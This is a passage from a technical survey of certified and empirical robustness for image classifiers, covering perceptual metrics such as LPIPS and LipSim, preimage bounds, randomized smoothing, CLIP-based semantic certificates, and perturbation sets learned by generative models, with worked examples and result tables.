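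Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, but here it raised accuracy. Before the additional training on NIGHTS, the best robust CLIP model agreed with people on 92.3% of the NIGHTS choices, compared with 87.2% for the original CLIP model. In the filtering test, a robust CLIP model recognized 75.0% of the attacked pornographic images.

These results are empirical, so a better attack could lower them. *LipSim* (2023), by contrast, offers a metric that is provably robust to small ℓ2 changes. Choosing a metric also remains a problem for attack designers. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because individual measures can give conflicting results on adversarial images and an optimizer can exploit any one of them.

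### Transfer to unforeseen attacks

Later tests showed that robustness from perceptual training depends strongly on the training radius. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with AlexNet's LPIPS at two radii. At radius 1, accuracy against four unseen attacks together was 27.8%, the same as in the original study. At radius 0.5, it was 2.1%, though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 71.6% to 86.6%.

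The 2022 paper also adds a penalty to the training loss. For each training image, the penalty grows with the largest distance between the network's outputs for any two images in its perturbation set. At radius 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against the four unseen attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 1.5 points. At radius 1, it raised accuracy under the Lagrangian attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against the four unseen attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

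*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including attacks limited by LPIPS. Average robustness had improved over the years, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Perceptual distance may not be essential for transfer, since *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reached 26.1% against the unseen attacks from the 2020 study by training on several ℓp norms.

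The penalty in the 2022 paper comes from a theorem that bounds how much a classifier's worst-case loss rises when it is trained against a threat model S but faces a broader one, T. The rise is at most ρσV(T), where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and σ is that of the part of the network that turns features into class scores. V(T) is the largest distance between the features of any two images in the same perturbation set under T, averaged over the data.

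A defender who doesn't know T cannot compute V(T), so the argument needs a rule that bounds V(T) using V(S). No such rule exists if S allows only the unaltered image, because V(S) is then zero however much the features vary under T. The paper proves that a rule exists for certain linear features when S is an ℓp ball and T adds a second ball in another norm. It does not prove this for deep networks or LPIPS balls. *Position* (2024), which reviews this work, finds little theory to predict which other attacks a given defense will resist.

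## What can be certified when distance is measured in a network's features

A perceptual ball contains every image x′ whose features φ(x′) lie within ε of φ(x), where φ is a fixed network such as the one used in LPIPS. These features lie in an ordinary ball, but a classifier takes images as input, so a verifier needs the ball's preimage under φ.

Bound propagation runs in the opposite direction, from inputs to outputs. For a perceptual ball, the only obvious limit on the inputs is that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, call the bounds that follow from such a limit almost vacuous. Computing the exact preimage, the set of inputs whose outputs fall within given limits, is intractable in general. Their method, INVPROP, instead finds linear inequalities that every input in the preimage satisfies. It starts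 with loose bounds on every unit and uses the limits on the outputs to tighten the bounds in earlier layers. It repeats this many times, because each layer's bounds now depend on those of all the others. On one control problem, the sets it found were over 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones.

INVPROP accepts only linear limits on the outputs, as does the method in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). An LPIPS ball meets this condition. The normalized activations of each layer have a total squared length of 1, so with five layers φ(x) always has squared length 5 (unless every channel at some position is zero). Two feature vectors of that length are within ε of each other exactly when

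⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩ ≥ 5 − ε²/2,

which is a single linear inequality in φ(x′). The normalization itself is harder to handle, because it divides by a length, and INVPROP's formulas cover linear layers and ReLUs. Kotha and colleagues tested control problems, ordinary robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody appears to have applied the method to a perceptual distance.

### Perceptual balls and ℓ2 balls

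Good certificates exist for ℓ2 balls, so one could certify a perceptual ball by enclosing it in an ℓ2 ball and certifying that. This works only if the feature map φ cannot shrink distances too much.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ, so that

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

If the feature map φ has Lipschitz constant L, every image within ℓ2 distance ε/L of x has features within ε of φ(x). The ℓ2 ball of radius ε/L therefore lies inside the perceptual ball, so a certificate for the perceptual ball also covers it. Certifying only the ℓ2 ball leaves the rest of the perceptual ball unchecked.

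Enclosing the perceptual ball requires a bound from below, with some constant m > 0:

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≥ m‖x′ − x‖.

If this holds, no image in the perceptual ball is further than ε/m from x.

For example, the network φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01·x₂) has L = 1 and m = 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the perceptual ball is an ellipse that extends 0.1 from its center in the x₁ direction and 10 in the x₂ direction. The largest ℓ2 ball inside it has radius 0.1, and the smallest one around it has radius 10. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 10 would have to cover changes of 10 in x₁, 100 times what the perceptual ball permits. The ellipse fills only 1% of the enclosing disk, so the classifier could be stable on the whole ellipse and still fail almost everywhere else in the disk.

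If φ ignored x₂, m would be zero and the ellipse would become an infinite strip. For images, the limits on pixel values keep the set bounded, but this hardly helps because two CIFAR-10 images can be as far as 55.4 apart.

Networks that recognize objects discard information by design. A ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, and LPIPS removes the overall strength of the activations at each position. If two different images have the same features, no positive m exists.

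### Classifying from the same features

A perceptual certificate becomes easy if the classifier uses the image only through φ. Suppose that each class score is a function of φ(x) and changes by at most K per unit of feature distance. On a perceptual ball of radius ε, the top score can fall by at most Kε and any other can rise by at most Kε, so the answer is stable whenever

ε < margin / (2K).

This argument needs neither L nor m. It doesn't even require knowing which images are in the ball.

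The difficult part is choosing φ. The certificate is informative only if φ was chosen independently as a model of perception and if small distances under φ include the changes that should not matter. Any classifier qualifies if its own class scores serve as φ, because each score is then a feature and K = 1. The certificate would then mean only that the answer cannot change unless the scores change enough, which is true of every classifier and guarantees nothing about what people see.

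Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, used the shortcut to obtain what they believe were the first certificates for LPIPS balls. Their classifier stores labeled points, called prototypes, in the feature space of AlexNet and gives each image the label of the nearest one. Training moves the prototypes to enlarge the certified radii.

Suppose an image's features are 0.6 from the nearest "cat" prototype and 1.0 from the nearest "dog" prototype. Moving the features by r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r. The label therefore stays "cat" as long as r is below (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. This argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for many kinds of distance.

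Euclidean distance allows a better bound. The boundary between two prototypes is then a flat surface halfway between them, and the distance to it is

(1.0² − 0.6²) / (2 × distance between the prototypes).

If the prototypes are 0.8 apart, the distance to the boundary is 0.4, twice the previous bound. The program repeats the calculation for every prototype of another class and keeps the smallest result.

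The nearest point on that boundary may not be the feature vector of any image. Requiring it to be one would make the problem intractable, but Voráček and Hein impose two conditions that the features of every image satisfy. At each grid position, the vector of channel values must have a fixed length and no negative entries. With two channels, the allowed values form a quarter circle instead of a plane, so an adversary can't move the features off that arc. The resulting problem is not convex, but a search over a single number gives a valid lower bound on the distance. These conditions greatly increased the certified radii.

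On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier was 80.3% accurate on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. The Lagrangian attack reduced its accuracy to 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. The same attack left the perceptually trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues with only 9.8% accuracy. Ghazanfari and colleagues list that 9.8% for an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and Voráček and Hein compare it directly with the 40.5%, so the certified radius is presumably also 0.5.

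However, the same classifier is very fragile under small pixel changes:

| ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy | ℓ2 limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Attacks that change pixel values by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, lower accuracy by more than 30 points. They do not contradict the certificates, because tiny pixel changes can cause large LPIPS distances. If the figures refer to the same test images, at least 38.5% of the images have both a perceptual certificate and an adversarial example within 4/255, and those adversarial examples must lie outside the certified LPIPS ball.

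Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether robustness to LPIPS changes transfers to other threat models, although results from perceptual adversarial training had suggested that it does. No later work appears to have certified a classifier on an LPIPS ball.

### Certifying the metric against pixel changes

The prototype classifier would be less fragile if small pixel changes could not move the features far. *LipSim* builds a metric with this property. Its feature extractor f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because each of its 27 layers does, and its outputs have length 1. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, as in DreamSim:

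d(x, x′) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩.

Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖₂, so the distance to any fixed image also changes by at most ‖δ‖₂.

The main theorem concerns two-alternative judgments, in which the metric decides whether x₀ or x₁ looks more like a reference image x. The decision depends on the difference between the two distances:

d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀) = ⟨f(x), f(x₀) − f(x₁)⟩.

If an adversary changes only the reference image, this difference moves by at most ‖δ‖₂ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. The decision is therefore safe up to the radius

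R = |d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

For example, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.2 and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, then R = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The general Lipschitz bound of Tsuzuku and colleagues divides by 2 instead of 0.5, which gives 0.05. The theorem's bound is tighter because moving f(x) changes both distances, and much of the change cancels when x₀ and x₁ have similar features.

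The extractor was first trained to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet photographs, then trained on the human choices in NIGHTS with a loss that penalizes gaps below a set minimum between the two distances. The table gives the share of NIGHTS choices that the metric matched, and the share that it provably still matches under every ℓ2 change up to the stated radius.

| Gap required in training | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
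|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

DreamSim has no certificate. An attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lowers its agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%, and a limit of 2 lowers it to 0.9%. Under the same attacks, the 1-Lipschitz metric with 85.6% natural agreement still agrees with people on 82.9% and 72.2% of choices. Its certificates cover only 11.2% of choices at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, far below the 82.9% that remains under the slightly larger attack limit of 0.5. Either the bound is loose or the attack misses many errors.

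*LipSim* certifies a metric against ℓ2 changes to one image, not a classifier on a perceptual ball. A Lipschitz constant of 1 ensures that the ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the feature ball of radius ε, but it does not limit how far the feature ball extends beyond the ℓ2 ball. A prototype classifier built on these features would have guarantees for both balls, because every certified feature radius would also be a certified ℓ2 radius. It would also suffer any loss of accuracy caused by making the features 1-Lipschitz.

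Randomized smoothing can give similar guarantees for networks whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the unit-length features of many noisy copies of an image. Let s be the average of (1 + cosine similarity)/2 between the features of the noisy copies and those of the original. For every change of ℓ2 length up to ε, the averaged features of the changed image have a cosine similarity to the original features of at least

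2Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9, s is 0.95, and a change of length 0.25 leaves the similarity at 0.75 or more. This bound can certify any later step that compares features by cosine similarity, such as image search. The encoder needs no retraining, although Xia and colleagues add small trained modules before and after it to make its features more stable under noise.

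*Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints platforms use to recognize copies of known images. It certifies that no ℓ2 change below a given radius can turn a match into a non-match if the attacker can change only the submitted copy.

These methods depend on sampling, as does the earlier method of center smoothing, which returns the center of a small ball containing at least half of the noisy outputs. *LipSim* criticizes center smoothing because the method's proof needs the triangle inequality. Many perceptual metrics satisfy this inequality only approximately, which makes the bound very loose.

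### Classifiers on pretrained encoders

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, combine a classifier in feature space with a bound on how much pixel changes can alter the encoder's features. They start from a CLIP encoder already trained to resist attacks and adjust it so that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The classifier fits one Gaussian per class and picks the class with the best score. Each score is a quadratic function of the features, so a formula gives a radius in feature space within which the predicted class cannot change. So far, the method certifies a ball in the encoder's features, as the prototype classifier does.

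Dividing the certified radius in feature space by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch distances near x, gives an ℓ2 radius in pixels. The table compares the certified accuracy reported for this method on ImageNet with that of two methods that remove noise with a diffusion model.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
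| Gaussian classifier on CLIP features | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| Carlini and others | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |

On CIFAR-10, they report 78.2% at radius 0.5 and 40.5% at radius 1, with 90.1% accuracy on unaltered images.

But they estimate the local Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which extrapolates from gradients at sampled points. If the encoder stretches distances more at a point the sample missed, the estimate is too low and the radius too large. These percentages therefore depend on an unproved estimate, unlike the smoothing results in the table, which hold with a stated confidence. A proved upper bound on the constant would turn the percentages into certificates but would probably shrink the radii.

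Their theory also covers features that are not exactly Gaussian. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the divergence between the real features and the fitted Gaussians is k, certified accuracy falls by at most √(k/2) from its value for exact Gaussians. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points. This result does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

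### Rotating an image's embedding toward a description

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify robustness to changes described in words, such as making an object more triangular. They use CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. To classify an image with embedding z, CLIP compares z with the embedding u_c of a text describing each class c, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and picks the class with the largest inner product ⟨z, u_c⟩.

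The certificate takes four steps:

1. Embed two texts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two embeddings span a plane.
2. Split z into a part inside the plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ perpendicular to it.
3. Rotate the part inside the plane toward the second text and keep z⊥ fixed. With perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂ in the plane, the embedding at angle θ is r(cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂) + z⊥.
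4. Find every angle at which two classes have equal scores. The difference between two scores always has the form A cos θ + B sin θ + C, so a formula gives these angles exactly.

Sorting the angles divides the rotation into intervals, and the label is constant within each. For example, suppose the leading class is ahead of its only rival by 0.03 cos θ − 0.04 sin θ + 0.01. Its lead is 0.04 at θ = 0 and reaches zero at 48.4°, so the label is the same at every angle in between.

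In one example, CLIP labels a photograph as gyoza. Rotating toward "triangular" changes the label to samosa after 77% of the way to the target, and rotating toward "soft" changes it to dumplings after 63%. Rotating toward "on a plate" does not change it.

These intervals are exact for the path of embeddings. To test whether the path resembles real changes, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which a property changes gradually. They fitted an arc through the embeddings of each sequence and compared the share of the arc that keeps the original label with the share of the certified path that does. The baseline, ExactLine, blends the pixels of the first and last images along a straight line. The end of the certified path can come from a text or from the last image in the sequence. The table shows the average difference between the shares, in percentage points, for six of the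 tests.

| Images and property | ExactLine | End set by text | End set by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Generated food, color | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Real cars, color | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Real cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real objects (Caltech101), style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

The certified paths usually match the image sequences better than pixel blending does, but for aircraft seen from different angles, the certified share is still wrong by more than a quarter of the range on average. Several other tests gave a difference of zero, but Yang and colleagues caution that this can happen simply because the label never changes along the sequence. The comparison with real photographs is also partly circular, because CLIP helped choose and order them.

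The construction does not ensure that each embedding on the path is the embedding of some image. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP places images and texts in completely separate regions of the embedding space, and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) still describes this separation after many attempts to reduce it. Rotating an image's embedding toward a text's embedding may therefore move it away from the region that images occupy.

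Yang and colleagues account for this with a budget δ. At a given angle, the label also holds for every embedding within δ of the path if the leading class leads each rival c′ by more than δ‖u_c − u_c′‖. Suppose the two class embeddings in the example above are 0.5 apart. With δ = 0.02, the lead must exceed 0.01, which reduces the certified rotation from 48.4° to 36.9°. With δ = 0.08, even the original image is not certified.

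They vary δ rather than measure how large it has to be, and they test random embeddings near the path. That test checks the algebra but involves no new images. Their formal assumption requires δ to be at least the distance between any matching image and text. No lead can exceed ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so a δ of 1 or more rules out every certificate. Two embeddings are at least 1 apart when their cosine similarity is 0.5 or lower, and matching images and texts in CLIP typically have a similarity of only about 0.3, which puts them more than 1 apart.

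The guarantee depends on the distance from the path to the embedding of a suitably altered photograph, which may be much smaller. In the gyoza example, the dataset images closest to the end of the "triangular" path have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to that endpoint, a distance of 0.4. A photograph of the same gyoza folded into a triangle might be closer, but no such photograph exists.

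## Perturbation sets produced by a generative model

Certifying a perceptual ball means working backward from features to images. A generator g runs in the convenient direction, from codes to images. For an input x, it defines the perturbation set

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

which contains every image that g makes from x and a code in the latent ball.

Suppose the code is a single number and g(z, x) = (1 + 0.1z) · x, which multiplies all pixel values by the same factor. With ε = 2, S(x) contains x at every brightness from 80% to 120% of the original. If the code has one number per pixel and g(z, x) = x + z, S(x) is a norm ball. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, treat norm balls and rotations as cases where g is known in advance. They learn g from data for changes that have no formula, such as snowfall.

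Such a set is simple to attack because projected gradient descent changes the code instead of the pixels, and a code that leaves the ball only has to be shortened to length ε. The search also has fewer dimensions, though it can still miss the worst image. Robey and colleagues use codes of eight numbers for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 pixel values.

### Generators without an input image

An unconditional generator g(z) produces the same set of images whatever x is. If it was trained on handwritten digits, its latent ball maps to digits of every class, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Adding a class y as a second input fixes the intended label, but g(z, 7) need not look like the seven in x.

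Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a class-conditional generator to attack classifiers. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. The attack starts from a random code and searches nearby codes for one that generates an image that the target classifier mislabels but an auxiliary classifier still assigns to the requested class.

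One of their targets was an MNIST classifier certified on 94.2% of images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Five people labeled each generated image that fooled it, and for 88.8% of these images the majority chose the class the generator had been asked to produce. The certificates remain valid because the generated images need not be close to any image in the dataset.

For images meant to show the digit 1, the agreement was only 57.3%. It is reasonable to give every image in a small norm ball around x the same label as x, but a generator may produce images that belong to another class or to none. A certified set contains infinitely many images, so nobody can check them all by hand.

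### Learning a set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter tie the set to x by training on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has three networks:

- The encoder takes both images and outputs a mean μ(x, x̃) and a standard deviation σ(x, x̃) for each number in the code.
- The prior network takes only x and outputs μ(x) and σ(x).
- The decoder g(z, x) turns a code and the original image into a changed image.

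Training draws z from the encoder's Gaussian distribution and minimizes the average of

½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + β · KL(encoder's Gaussian ‖ prior's Gaussian).

The first term trains the decoder to reproduce x̃. The KL divergence keeps the codes of real changes close to the codes that the prior network predicts from x alone. Without it, the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and a ball around the prior's mean might contain none of them. If the two Gaussians have the same standard deviation in a coordinate and their means are two standard deviations apart, that coordinate adds 2β to the loss. The standard objective has β = 1, but Wong and Kolter lowered β to 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

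Once training ends, the encoder is no longer needed to generate images. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε},

where σ(x) multiplies u coordinate by coordinate. The prior network thus shifts and stretches the ball separately for each input. With μ(x) = (0.2, 1), σ(x) = (0.5, 0.1) and ε = 2, the first number in the code can range from −0.8 to 1.2, but the second only from 0.8 to 1.2.

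Wong and Kolter prove that if the training loss for a pair is low enough, a ball of suitable radius contains a code that decodes to a close approximation of x̃. They also note that their images avoid the blurriness typical of variational autoencoders because the decoder modifies an existing image instead of generating a new one.

For CIFAR-10, they paired each training image with 12 corrupted versions, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. The decoder's target was always a corrupted image, so nothing ensures that S(x) contains x. A second dataset contains about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. It has no neutral version of a scene, so they paired the lighting conditions at random.

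### What the radius means

The radius ε measures distance from the prior's mean in units of the prior's standard deviation. Wong and Kolter encode pairs from a validation set, measure how far each encoder mean lies from the prior's mean, and set ε to the largest distance. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions this gave 28, although half of the codes were within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. A few extreme pairs therefore determine the size of the ball.

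The same radius can cover different sets of perturbations in different models. In the brightness example, replacing 0.1 with 0.2 in the generator halves the radius needed for the same set. Dividing by the prior's standard deviation corrects for this difference in scale, but training can still arrange the codes in many ways. When Wong and Kolter trained a second model only on pairs of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the median distance rose from 3.9 to 10.8. A radius of 10.2 covers three quarters of the codes in the first model but less than half in the second, although both learned the same corruptions.

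The same radius can also allow different amounts of change to different inputs. With ε = 2, the brightness generator can change a pixel value of 0.5 by 0.1, but a value of 0.1 by only 0.02. In a learned model, the allowed change can vary with the image because μ(x), σ(x) and the decoder's output all depend on it.

Reducing the radius ε mostly removes whole types of corruption instead of making every type milder, so ε doesn't measure severity either. In the CIFAR-10 model, a radius of 5 includes the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data but leaves out the snow, frost and fog.

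### Generators that need no pairs

Photographs of the same street sign in sunshine and in snow, taken from the same position, are hard to collect, so Robey and colleagues work with separate collections of sunny and snowy images that need no labels or matching scenes. They use MUNIT, an image-to-image translation system that splits an image into a code for its content and a code for conditions such as weather. The perturbation set contains the images produced by keeping the content code fixed and varying the other code within a cube. Training makes the translated images as a group resemble the snowy collection, but there is no correct snowy version of each scene to compare them with. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the learned changes are not guaranteed to match real conditions.

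Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, need no examples of the change. They use StyleGAN, a generator with separate codes for coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and fine features, mainly color. Their method first searches for codes that approximately reproduce x. It then keeps the coarse codes and replaces the fine ones with codes that make the classifier fail.

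This assumes that the fine codes do not affect the label, which would be false for traffic lights. Wong and Kolter add that it is not obvious which changes such a set will contain.

Gowal and colleagues also showed why an adversarial search can be better than random sampling. They trained StyleGAN on colored digits, 99.9% of them red, then used it to train a simple classifier to recognize digits of all colors. Random fine codes gave 53.6% accuracy, because they rarely produced green or blue digits. Searching for the worst codes gave 85.0%. When the generator's training colors were balanced, random codes did slightly better (88.6% against 85.1%).

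Many attacks published since 2023 use pretrained diffusion models, which also remove the need for pairs. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying process. An encoder turns the image into a code z₀, and the program mixes in noise:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise.

A smaller ᾱ_t means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into an image. Some attacks make small changes to the noisy code. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) discusses this technique in connection with stopping AI models from working out where a photograph was taken. *ScoreAdv* (2025) pushes each denoising step toward a wrong label while mixing in a noisy copy of a reference image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the full denoising process and optimizes the code directly, relying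 on the decoder to keep the changes smooth.

An attack defines a perturbation set only if its changes have a stated limit. *SCOOTER* notes that some diffusion attacks limit the code with an ℓp norm but leave pixel changes unrestricted. In its study of six attacks, 346 participants rated how real images looked on a five-point scale, and an attack passed if its images scored within 0.2 points of ordinary photographs. None of the three diffusion attacks passed.

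### Training on learned sets

Wong and Kolter used their CIFAR-10 perturbation set for adversarial training, with seven attack steps in the latent ball of radius 28. The table compares the resulting classifier with others. "New corruptions" are three types absent from training. The last three columns give accuracy under a 50-step attack on the latent codes, at the radii that contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the real corruptions' codes.

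| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | New corruptions | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Real corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
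| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

At the largest tested radius, training on the learned set gave more than twice the accuracy of ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training. Wong and Kolter expected this, because the norm-trained classifiers were trained for a different goal and without corrupted images. The attack also uses the same generator as the learned-set training, so accuracy on the actual corruptions is a fairer test. On that test, learned-set training still beat ℓ2 training by 16 points. However, training on random samples from the set worked just as well on those images, so the adversarial search helped mainly against the attack on codes.

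ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training also withstood that attack better than training on the real corruptions did, at all three radii, despite much lower accuracy on the corruptions themselves. This suggests that the latent ball contains damaging images unlike the 12 corruptions, perhaps including some that resemble pixel noise.

For the lighting dataset, the task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The three radii enclose the codes of 50%, 75% and 100% of the real lighting changes.

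| Training | Real lighting changes | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Real lighting changes | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training scored 8.3 points higher than training on real lighting changes at the full radius, but 3.5 points lower on the real changes. At the full radius, the attack began to cast dark shadows over objects, so some of the remaining errors may be on images where a person could not identify the material either.

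Robey and colleagues compared their method with norm-ball adversarial training on changes in brightness, whereas Wong and Kolter did not test ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training on lighting. The classifiers were trained on labeled dark images and tested on real bright ones. Robey and colleagues also used unlabeled bright images to train the generator. They either tried several random codes in the generator and trained the classifier on the most damaging result, or used gradients to search for a damaging code.

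| Dataset | Ordinary | Norm ball | Worst random code | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 30.5% | 36.2% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 40.3% | 34.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |

Both ways of using the generator beat norm-ball training on both datasets, although neither was consistently the better one.

A learned set can also help with changes stronger than those the generator learned from. In another test on traffic signs, Robey and colleagues trained the generator on mild haze and tested the classifier on the thickest haze in the dataset. The classifier reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for norm-ball training and 47.5% for ordinary training, even though both of those methods had labeled examples of mild haze.

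## Verifying a classifier joined to a generator

Training on generated images makes a classifier's errors rarer but doesn't guarantee that none remain. To certify a classifier f on a learned perturbation set S(x), a verifier can treat the generator g and the classifier as one network, f∘g, which passes the image from g to f. For a fixed x, the generated image depends only on the code z, so f gives the same label on all of S(x) exactly when f∘g gives the same label for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. This is ordinary norm-ball robustness with codes in place of images, so any verifier that supports every layer of g and f can attempt the proof.

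Enclosing the generated images in a box and verifying f on the box can give loose bounds, because the box ignores how the pixels depend on each other. Suppose z lies between 0 and 1, the generator outputs the two pixels g(z) = (z, 1 − z), and the classifier's score is x₁ + x₂. The score is 1 for every generated image, but the box lets each pixel range from 0 to 1 independently, so it allows any score from 0 to 2.

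Interval propagation through the joined network f∘g still returns 0 to 2, because it computes the same two pixel intervals as before. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to track how both pixels depend on z. Linear bound propagation does this by carrying the expressions z and 1 − z forward, so z cancels when the next layer adds them.

Curved sets cause a further problem, because a convex enclosure of a curved set also contains images outside the set. Suppose a bright dot moves along a row of three pixels, from pixel 1 at z = 0 to pixel 2 at z = 1 and pixel 3 at z = 2, fading out of one pixel as it fades into the next. The score x₂ + |x₁ − x₃| equals 1 for every image on this path. But any convex enclosure of the path also contains the average of its first and last images, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has two half-bright dots and a score of 0. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman,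 Gehr and Vechev, 2020) makes the same point with faces. The average of a head turned left and a head turned right is a meaningless overlay of the two, but every verifier that uses a single convex enclosure has to include it.

### Following a line of codes

ExactLine (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) avoids enclosures when the inputs form a line segment and the network is piecewise linear. It cuts the segment wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Between two cuts the layer is linear and maps each piece to another line segment, so the program needs to track only the endpoints. It then does the same for the next layer.

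In the moving-dot example, the only cut is at z = 1, which splits the path into two straight pieces, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and from there to (0, 0, 1). The difference x₁ − x₃ changes sign only at this cut, so the score is linear on each piece. The score equals 1 at all three endpoints, so it equals 1 on the whole path.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues note that this is rarely a serious problem for classifiers, but better generators produce more pieces. To save memory, their method, ApproxLine, checks for chains with more than 1,000 endpoints before each convolutional layer. In each such chain, it encloses runs of short neighboring pieces in shared boxes and keeps the long pieces exact. It then uses interval arithmetic to propagate the boxes through the remaining layers.

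For example, suppose the chain connects the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and its four pieces carry 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the codes. A ReLU layer replaces negative coordinates with zero and cuts two pieces in half, which makes six. The first five now lie close together, so one box can replace them. It spans 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and 2 to 4.5 in the second, and it carries 60% of the codes. The sixth piece stays exact. The final layer labels the whole box correctly but mislabels part of the sixth piece, so at least 60% of the codes lead to the right label.

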